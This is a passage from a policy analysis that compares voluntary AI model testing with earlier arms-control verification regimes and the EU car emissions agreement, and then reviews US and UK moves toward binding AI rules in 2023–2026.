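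This schedule made the agreement appear to be on track for a long time. In 2004 the average for all new cars was 163 grams, slightly below the range European carmakers had set themselves for 2003. But the industry had made only half of the promised cut, 23 grams out of 46, with about four years left. The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) notes that cars had also become significantly bigger and more powerful. By 2007 the average was 158 grams, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*, still 18 grams short of the target with a year or two to go.

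The European Commission had repeatedly warned that it might legislate, the kind of threat Segerson and Miceli describe. In February 2007 it concluded that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and said it would propose a law. The European Union adopted *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, to be reached through better engines, and left a further cut of 10 grams to other measures, such as biofuels. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a penalty if it missed. The target covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*.

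About eleven years passed between the carmakers' promise and the law, and seventeen before the law applied in full. Nobody knows whether the EU would have legislated in 1998 without the agreement, so not all of this delay can be attributed to it. A dispute between two commissioners also held up the new strategy, according to Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday* (2007). Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, wanted a law, while Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner, opposed binding targets.

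Still, the agreement probably caused some of the delay. Once the Commission concluded that the agreement was failing, the EU passed a law in a little over two years despite that opposition. The failure removed the best argument for waiting, although growing concern about climate change also contributed.

The voluntary period also made the law easier to write. In 2000 the EU had set up a scheme to monitor average emissions from new cars, and its regulation explicitly builds on this "well-established process of measuring and monitoring". Member states already collected data on newly registered cars and sent them to the Commission, and the law used such data to judge whether each manufacturer had met its target. It also kept the voluntary commitments' approach to which emissions counted and which cars the target covered. The European Commission (2010) continued to publish figures for each carmakers'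 association so that readers could compare results from before and after the law.

In this case the agreement seems to have raised v for several years, while the accompanying work lowered K. But the monitoring scheme was never voluntary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had created it by a formal decision, so it kept producing data whether or not the results embarrassed the carmakers. The Network, by contrast, has produced useful methods but no comparable record of developers' behaviour.

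Emissions fell markedly in 2008 and 2009, shortly before and after the law passed, although the EU only partly achieved its earlier objectives, according to a European Parliament summary. The law may have helped, since carmakers knew it was coming, but those were also recession years, when many buyers wanted cheaper cars.

### From companies and voters to states

The economic theory fits AI developers better than the Network's members. A developer can grant access in the hope of avoiding a law, just as a chemical company can reduce its pollution. No legislature can impose a treaty on states, so a powerful state that dislikes a proposed treaty can refuse to sign it and has little need to cooperate voluntarily to prevent it. It may still find the Network useful as an answer to allies who ask for more.

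Developers could indirectly delay a treaty by giving evaluators voluntary access. If a parliament decides not to legislate because of that access, its government will have no legal power to inspect AI companies at home. The government would then have trouble promising that power to foreign inspectors, and would still have to persuade parliament to legislate.

The experiments on voters need even more caution. Participants learned about the mild option moments before they chose, whereas few voters are likely to have heard of the Network. If the Network reassures anyone, it is probably ministers, officials and the journalists who follow them. The policy graduates and government officials in the experiments are closer to these people, but they made quick, hypothetical choices with no lobbyists or foreign governments involved. The effect may well run in the same direction in real negotiations,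 but its size there is unknown. The size matters because a fall of 15 points would turn 60% support into a minority but would leave a comfortable majority if support began at 80%.

The EU could pass its law on carmakers without their consent, but a treaty on AI would need the agreement of the states it restricted. If voluntary testing failed, no body like the Commission could propose a binding replacement and have it adopted over those states' objections. Failure would also be harder to recognize, because the Network has set no target for the safety of AI models. Biological weapons are a closer parallel, since states have exchanged declarations about them for decades without agreeing on inspectors.

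## What earlier verification regimes show

In at least four cases since the 1970s, governments prepared for arms inspections before agreeing to them. Binding agreements followed in three: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and the IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997. In the fourth, on biological weapons, negotiations for a binding agreement collapsed in 2001. Supporters of the Network can cite the first three cases and skeptics the fourth, but the evidence is not clear-cut for either side.

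### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so anyone monitoring a test ban has to tell the two apart, often from thousands of kilometres away. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues all became apparent between 1958 and 1963. In 1958 experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva and worked out what a network of 180 monitoring posts could detect. But the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 left underground tests legal and contained no verification.

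In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a standing Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists. The fullest account is *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all of its twenty years, so they know the group's history well but have some reason to rate it highly.

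In a 1984 report, the Group of Scientific Experts described its task as finding ways to detect and identify seismic events to help verify a comprehensive test ban. It later listed 32 countries whose experts had contributed national research, including rivals such as the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan.

The group ran three trials. The first lasted two months in late 1984. Stations in 37 countries, 75 in all, sent basic readings, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was, to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The trial showed that equipment and standards needed more work. The second lasted seven weeks in 1991, and its 60 stations in 34 countries also sent recordings of the ground's movement. Four centres analysed the data and had to merge their lists of events, which convinced the group that a treaty should have only one centre. The third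 trial began in 1995, while diplomats were already negotiating the treaty, and tested a complete system with a single centre.

The group's first ten years of technical cooperation did not make the Soviet Union and its allies more flexible. They wanted to move in small steps throughout that decade, and for much of it Soviet experts attended no technical workshops outside Geneva. This changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the new leadership seems to have been the cause. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador spoke in favour of exchanging full recordings, and the following May Soviet experts visited NORSAR.

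In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each used its own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Some Americans had suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed 150-kiloton limit, partly because the rock under the Soviet site transmits seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the dispute over the size of Soviet tests ended after the experiment.

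When treaty negotiations opened in January 1994, the diplomats relied heavily on the seismologists' work. They drew most of the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations from the third trial and accepted the group's list of 120 auxiliary stations with slight changes. The trial's software later moved to Vienna and became the first system for processing the treaty's seismic data. Many of the experts went on to help carry out the treaty, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a report by the London research group VERTIC.

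The treaty also uses stations that detect sound waves in the air and the oceans or collect radioactive particles and gases. Experts had little shared international experience with these methods and first had to establish what each could do. Yet they agreed on networks totaling 151 stations in less than two years. The comparison with the seismic network is imperfect because they could copy its general design. Still, their speed suggests that governments that want a treaty can sometimes reach agreement without decades of joint trials.

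The treaty came twenty years after the group's first meeting, and the timing depended mainly on events outside the group. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026), the UN General Assembly voted unanimously for negotiations in November 1993, but the talks progressed seriously only after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995.

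VERTIC credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. That is probably fair for the early 1980s, but the group started its work at a time of more interest, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban in the late 1970s. VERTIC also reports that Ola Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, thought scientists could prepare before governments had committed to negotiating. But he thought the formal link to the Geneva conference had mattered, because it gave governments a framework in which to send experts and pay for stations.

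This success is incomplete because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Eight of them had not ratified it in 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and some opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance, even after more than twenty years of work on verification. Because the treaty is not in force, inspectors have no right to visit the site of a suspected test. The monitoring stations operate anyway and detected every North Korean test from 2006 to 2017.

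Under the treaty, the organisation in Vienna collects and analyses the data, but each member state decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a violation. The network of institutes that Scholefield and colleagues propose for AI would have much more authority, because it could have development paused.

### Field trials at the IAEA

The IAEA already had binding inspections in 1991, when a serious gap in them became obvious. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting. The agency's standard agreement covered all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice it mostly gave inspectors access to particular points in declared facilities. In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2 to find better methods, and planned to finish in two years.

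Environmental sampling was one promising method. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth or collects soil, water or leaves, and a laboratory looks for traces of nuclear work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report for the US Congress, describes twelve field trials in eleven volunteer countries: Argentina, Australia, Hungary, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Russia hosted no trial, but a Russian laboratory helped analyse the samples.

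The inspectors discovered things that nobody had told them. In an Australian building where a small enrichment programme had closed 14 years earlier, they found uranium more depleted than Australia had declared, which turned out to come from the programme's first tests. At an American enrichment plant in Tennessee, they found plutonium that had arrived many years before in reprocessed uranium from another site. Both explanations were innocent, but the method had revealed activities the inspectors did not know about. That is much closer to what a treaty requires than confirming what a host has already said.

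The trials also showed how inspectors might accuse an innocent country. A scientist from an American laboratory apparently carried particles of nuclear material from his workplace to several sites, where inspectors picked them up in their samples. At another site, they found a particle of highly enriched uranium that did not match any activity there. The agency responded with stricter procedures, a clean laboratory and sampling teams of two, one to take the sample and one to hold the bag.

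No host was trying to deceive the inspectors, and the trials mostly took place at known sites. The Office of Technology Assessment thought finding undeclared sites would probably require more trials, because a cheating state would have more reason to build away from places inspectors visit. Sampling at sea near Japan had already given limited results because the water diluted the traces.

The IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, including the use of environmental sampling beyond declared facilities. According to the agency's announcement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, many of the new measures had gone through extensive field trials in cooperating countries. Formal negotiations lasted only from July 1996 to April 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes this speed to a relatively complete draft that the agency's staff had prepared.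 The IAEA says governments had already commented on earlier versions.

There were also strong political reasons for the agreement. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the work back to the discovery in Iraq. Its first volume also cites American leadership, worries about North Korea, and the willingness of the five recognised nuclear powers to accept at least some of the new measures themselves. Germany, which feared the cost to its industry, agreed only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. However, Rockwood, who was the agency's negotiator, points out in *Model Additional Protocol* that the protocol's origins predate the Iraqi discovery.

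One part of this history supports the skeptics. In 1992 the agency's staff proposed that states report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check whether the equipment had arrived where it should. Many governments objected that this would be expensive or impractical. In 1993 they settled on a voluntary scheme that covered exports and imports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment, and gave inspectors no new access. According to the *Review*, the Additional Protocol kept these limits with only a few changes. The voluntary scheme may have limited what the binding one could require. But largely the same governments negotiated both, and they might have insisted on the same limits anyway.

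The scheme also raised a problem that the Network could face with China. It needed a list of sensitive equipment, and the obvious one came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. Mexico objected that adopting such a list would mean endorsing the guidelines of a few countries without regard for the others. Governments eventually agreed to use the list "for reasons of convenience only" and to require the approval of the IAEA's board for any later changes, so countries outside the group accepted its technical work without recognizing its authority.

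The Additional Protocol still binds only the states that accept it. By December 2021, 152 states had signed one and 138 had put theirs into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state hiding a nuclear weapons program, as Iraq did, could refuse. But refusing would attract attention, and some countries require the protocol as a condition of nuclear trade.

### Practice inspections at chemical plants

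Inspectors looking for chemical weapons have to visit ordinary factories, because many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and in the late 1980s governments began testing the draft rules at plants in their own countries. In a typical trial, a chemical company volunteered a factory, government officials played the part of international inspectors, and the country reported the results to the other negotiators. Around twenty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, held these national trial inspections.

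The teams examined records, equipment and samples to see whether they could show that a plant was not making banned chemicals or diverting dangerous ones. They ran into practical questions that a draft treaty can easily overlook, such as how many days a visit takes, which records a factory keeps, and how to analyse a sample without learning a trade secret. Companies also learned what an inspection would cost them.

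Britain went further and practised challenge inspections at its own military sites. In a challenge inspection, one state demands to inspect a site in another because it suspects a violation. The United States had proposed very intrusive challenge inspections in 1984, but officials in several countries, including the United States, came to fear that foreign inspectors would see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The British exercises suggested a compromise: a site could cover sensitive equipment, put papers away and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. The inspectors would still see enough to judge whether the suspicion was justified.

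This compromise, called managed access, became part of the convention. The exercises are good evidence that practice can change what governments will accept, because they dealt with a specific fear that was holding up the talks. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general suggested borrowing several features of the new convention, including wider access, easier sampling and multiple-entry visas for inspectors. Developing countries generally opposed the suggestions at first, as the *Review* records, but the Additional Protocol eventually included simpler visa rules and its own form of managed access.

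The national trials were less adversarial than the name suggests, because each country inspected itself. The officials playing inspectors and the site's staff worked for the same side, or at least wanted the exercise to succeed. Rivals took part mainly by holding their own trials and reading one another's reports. The trials were still useful, because a Soviet official who had watched one at a Soviet plant could judge for himself what an American team would see there.

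The convention opened for signature in January 1993, about five years after the trials began, and entered into force in 1997. Again, much else had changed. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, the Cold War had ended, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Major chemical companies supported the treaty and helped design its inspections, partly to protect their reputations. Inspectors have since visited thousands of sites, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, the kind Britain had practised.

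### Declarations about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, imposed a complete ban but had no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and relevant research. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Members are politically committed to sending these declarations, but they face no penalty if they don't, and no international body checks whether the declarations are accurate.

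Participation has been poor. In the early years only a few dozen members sent a declaration. In 2010 roughly 70 of 163 did (43%), and the share did not reach half until the early 2020s. A declaration is also weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States, Britain and Russia then agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years because the three countries could not agree on access, especially to military facilities.

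Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to create binding verification. In 1992 and 1993 government experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site inspection, and concluded that some could be useful in combination. Britain and a few other countries held practice inspections at biological facilities. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a complete draft with compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk without catching cheats. That December the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed in that form.

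The voluntary exchange probably did not cause this failure. Negotiations started after nine years of declarations, and members wanted a protocol partly because the declarations were so incomplete. If the exchange had made a protocol seem unnecessary, members would hardly have spent six years negotiating one. The American objections were mainly about the protocol itself and would have applied without the voluntary exchange.

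It is harder to rule out that the voluntary measures delayed binding verification after 2001. Members held regular meetings on subjects such as national laws, laboratory safety and disease surveillance, and kept exchanging declarations. These activities had some value of their own, but they also gave governments something to do other than reopen the argument over inspections, which looks like the postponement effect. However, the United States would probably have blocked a new negotiation during most of those years anyway, so the meetings may not have caused the delay.

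In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on issues including compliance and verification. The group nearly agreed on a package of measures in December 2024 but did not reach the required consensus, and by the end of 2025 it had still not settled how to verify the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI-based verification system. Even if such a system worked, members would still have to agree on what it could examine, which was one of the main disputes in 2001.

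### Did the technical work cause the treaties?

The successes can make technical preparation look more effective than it is, because governments that want a treaty are also more likely to pay for trials. Suppose the major powers want a treaty on 20 of 40 arms-control problems. Half of those 20 end in a treaty, whether or not anyone has run trials, and none of the other 20 do. Governments run trials on 16 of the problems where they want a treaty and on 4 of those where they don't.

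Of the 20 problems with trials, 8 (40%) end in a treaty, compared with 2 (10%) of the 20 without trials. The trials seem to make a treaty four times as likely, although they have no effect in this example. Four real cases cannot rule out the same misleading pattern, especially since historians are more likely to write about preparations for treaties that exist than about expert groups whose work produced no treaty.

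In all three successes, political interest came before or alongside the technical work. The seismologists had a mandate from a negotiating body and started while three nuclear powers were discussing a ban. The IAEA's trials took place under a treaty that already required inspections. Chemical plants held their trials when most of the convention had already been drafted. None of these cases shows a purely technical network persuading reluctant governments to begin negotiating.

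The talks on biological weapons failed even though they had a mandate and the participation of rivals. The United States, Russia and China were all members, experts had studied the options, and there was a complete text. The talks failed partly because of a new American administration. Industry may also have contributed, since drug and biotechnology companies were much more worried about inspections than the big chemical companies had been. Biology is also harder to inspect, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence quickly. Better preparation therefore might not have saved the protocol.

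Technical work seems to have mattered more for what the treaties contained and how quickly negotiators could finish them. The evidence for this is more direct, because we can trace seismic stations from the third trial, a sampling method and the rules for managed access into the agreements. Without this work, negotiators would have had to invent something similar to each of these under pressure.

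The treaties that governments signed without much preparation support the same conclusion. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the science of detecting underground tests was too weak in 1963 for a satisfactory verification system, and the result was a partial ban. Another obstacle was that the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. By contrast, when political conditions improved in the early 1990s, negotiators on nuclear tests and chemical weapons could use methods that had already been tested.

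If that reading is right, preparation does little to decide when governments become willing to sign, but it affects how good a treaty they can sign once they are. Technical work may also make governments slightly more willing by removing a particular objection, as managed access did. This works best when the objection is sincere, because a government that does not want a treaty can usually find another flaw in its verification.

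Preparation can also go out of date before it is used. The seismologists published their first design in 1978 and had to revise it thoroughly in 1989 to account for computers and communications they could not have foreseen. They kept the basic plan, in which stations send data to an international centre, but replaced most of the equipment and software. AI tests go out of date much faster than seismometers. The Network's benchmarks will almost certainly be obsolete within twenty years, though its work on how to choose an objective or report uncertainty might still be useful.

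### How the Network compares

| | Nuclear test ban | Additional Protocol | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Experts from at least 32 countries | The IAEA and 11 host countries | Around 20 governments, with companies | About half of members in recent years | Ten governments |
| Did rivals take part? | Yes | Only partly; Russia analysed samples | Yes, at their own plants | Yes, but the Soviet Union hid its programme | No; China is outside |
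| What they practised | Sharing and analysing seismic data | Environmental sampling | Inspecting factories and military sites | Sending declarations; a few practice inspections | Running and scoring tests of AI models |
| What the treaty reused | Stations, software and design | Sampling methods and limits on reporting | Managed access and inspection procedures | No protocol | No treaty yet |
| Time from first joint work or trials to agreement | 20 years | About 4 years | About 5 years | None after 40 years | None after 2 years |
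| What else explains the outcome | End of the Cold War; pauses in testing | Iraq, North Korea and American pressure | Iraqi attacks, end of the Cold War, industry support | American rejection; difficulty of inspecting biology | Too early to say |

The Network has most in common with the seismologists. Both groups ran repeated trials in several countries, found that differences in equipment or settings spoiled comparisons, and wrote common procedures. But the seismologists worked for a body that negotiates treaties, and their stated purpose was a test ban. The Network's founding text mentions no treaty, and no negotiating body is waiting for the Network's results. The seismologists also had Soviet colleagues from the start, so when Soviet policy changed in 1986, the people who needed to work together already knew one another. Chinese evaluators would be joining a group that had written its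 methods without them.

The seismologists also did not need the testing country's consent, because a nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth. Norway could therefore study Soviet tests from its own territory. The Network has a similar advantage only with open-weight models, because a closed model produces no signal that a foreign institute can record.

Like the IAEA's field trials, the Network's exercises used cooperative partners and compared results from several laboratories. But the IAEA's inspectors collected their own samples on site and found things their hosts had not declared. The Network's testers have looked for unsafe behaviour in models, but not for facts developers had left out. The IAEA also had a permanent staff who could turn the results into a draft treaty, and a board with the authority to adopt it. Britain coordinates the Network but has no comparable authority over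 the other members.

The Network has not held practice inspections like the chemical industry's. Its members could learn from a similar trial at a data centre or an AI company, where officials would check a declaration while the company protected its trade secrets. Managed access is relevant because developers fear losing their weights and training methods, much as armies feared losing military secrets. Some AI companies might volunteer, as chemical companies did, if they expected inspections anyway and wanted a say in the rules.

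Members can easily neglect both the biological declarations and the Network, because neither arrangement penalises those that do little. The declarations contain states' claims about their own behaviour, which may be false. The Network produces test methods and results that others can often repeat, at least on open-weight models, so its output is more trustworthy but reveals much less about what any government or company is hiding.

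If political conditions for an AI treaty suddenly improved, negotiators would be better prepared to test models than to find hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states could probably get around verification based on chips or attached monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Negotiators might then ban only what they could already check, as their predecessors did in 1963.

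## Whether voluntary testing has displaced binding rules since 2023

Governments have tested advanced AI models with developers' consent since 2023, and several considered binding rules over the same period. This record is shorter than the history of arms control, but it is a more direct check on the postponement effect. It covers both testing by government evaluators, including UK AISI, the US center and the Network's other members, and voluntary pledges by companies to run their own checks or hire someone else to do so. American politicians who opposed binding rules in 2026 mostly relied on companies' willingness to police themselves. British ministers instead feared that a law might lose the country its access to American models.

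### American pledges and rules before 2026

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. Three months later President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The pledges evidently did not prevent this requirement, although it gave evaluators no access to the models. The US center's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued after President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but the change of president explains the cancellation better than anything about the tests does.

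In California, a voluntary pledge became law. Around the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The pledge probably made the law easier to write, since many of these companies already had a framework. The pledge may also have limited the law, which lets each company design its own framework.

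### The hacking tests and the White House accord

The Trump administration added one voluntary arrangement of each kind in 2026. The first was a framework for government tests of whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump ordered it on 2 June, and according to Stanciuc, officials finished it by their deadline and began discussing next steps. In October the framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The secrecy makes the framework less useful as groundwork for a law, because outside experts cannot criticise a procedure they have not seen. The tests also cover only hacking, so they would leave out biological weapons even if every company took part.

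The second arrangement was an accord between Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House released it on 29 September as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) is more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

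Supporters can present the accord as an early version of binding rules. Its text, quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Two weeks earlier, Republican Senator Thom Tillis had suggested that the industry work out how to regulate itself and that Congress then put some of the results into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, instead welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, a goal that doesn't require a later law.

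Skeptics can cite House Speaker Mike Johnson as a possible example of the postponement effect. After the White House meeting, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review. But Johnson held the same view before the accord existed. On 15 September he said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump had already called the alarm about AI a hoax. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the same resistance in Washington that day, even as technology companies issued increasingly urgent warnings. The accord gave Johnson a better argument for a position he already held. It may also have reassured Republicans who were less sure, but there is no direct evidence that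 it did.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire its own external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these steps gives the US center or any other government body access to a model.

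The deadlines could still help legislators by making failures easy to see. The EU moved quickly to regulate carmakers once they were clearly missing a target, and a company without an auditor on 1 January would be easy to criticise. But a company could meet every deadline without making its models any safer, so full compliance would be weak evidence that no law is needed.

### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

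On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have replaced voluntary access with a legal duty. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards for AI developers. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. The bill was domestic in scope, but it had much of what binding verification requires, including rules, reports from developers and mandated access.

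Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, objected. According to Roll Call, Cruz thought the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing patchwork of state laws. He warned against hasty or partisan legislation and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

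The timing does not show that the accord caused the block. None of the reasons Roll Call reports for the block concerned the accord. Cruz was working on a different bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and those talks had already stalled. Early that morning, before the White House released the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there would be no committee action before the November election and that Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

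A disputed bill is also unlikely to pass by unanimous consent, because a single objection blocks it. Suppose that 50 senators had doubts about Warner's bill and each had a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be about 8%, so the bill would probably have failed that day even if the companies had signed nothing. A recorded vote in which senators changed sides and cited the accord would be much better evidence of displacement.

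A more gradual influence is harder to rule out. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, so senators had two weeks to decide to wait for the result. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, did not want to wait. He doubted that companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. He also thought the Senate should return to Washington to deal with AI if a catastrophe happened before the election, which suggests that even the bill's supporters thought a crisis was more likely than argument to make Congress act.

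### Whether the pending bills build on government testing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has given the clearest American support for the view that voluntary testing can lead to law. His bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. In September Hawley said he was glad that the administration was doing some of this informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue. On 29 September he argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before deployment, on national security grounds. Informal testing had not satisfied him, but it seems to have given him something specific to make compulsory.

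But Hawley's bill would give the testing to the Energy Department, while the US center belongs to the Commerce Department. Congress can therefore adopt government testing without using the center that has experience with it. Two other bills have even less to do with the center's work, at least as Roll Call describes them. One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The other, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

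By early December, members of Congress had put forward stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None would override stronger state laws, so they could face one of Cruz's objections.

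A regulator in the Commerce Department could take over the US center's staff, tests and contacts with developers. That would be the clearest example so far of voluntary testing contributing to binding rules. But a new regulator could also start without them, and the center may have little to hand over if its hiring freeze continues and its senior officials leave for the White House. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would build on the center more directly, by giving it a legal basis and a budget.

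None of these proposals is law, but legislators were asking for more in December than in September, after the White House had offered them a testing framework and an accord. This is evidence against voluntary arrangements having greatly delayed binding rules in Congress. They could still have caused a small delay, because AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, and those incidents may have increased demand for rules by more than the voluntary arrangements reduced it.

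### Britain's promised law

Britain offers skeptics better evidence, because it has an experienced evaluation institute and its government has not kept a promise to legislate. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, included a looser commitment to seek appropriate legislation. The government was still treating voluntary testing as a step toward law in November 2024, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would bring in a law within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

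The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. Neither reported reason was that voluntary testing had made the law unnecessary.

Ministers were still undecided in September 2026. A government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how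 far rules should go or which risks they should address.

In October the government took a narrower approach. Narayan (2026) told Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and that UK AISI's work had shown why independent scrutiny matters. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. UK AISI put its name to the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government proposed its clause on foreign AI companies.

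The clause would work through supply chains. According to Smith, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or a data centre could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the powers could take time to have any effect. Voluntary testing seems to have helped the case for these powers, because Narayan cited it as a reason for the state to keep its own expertise.

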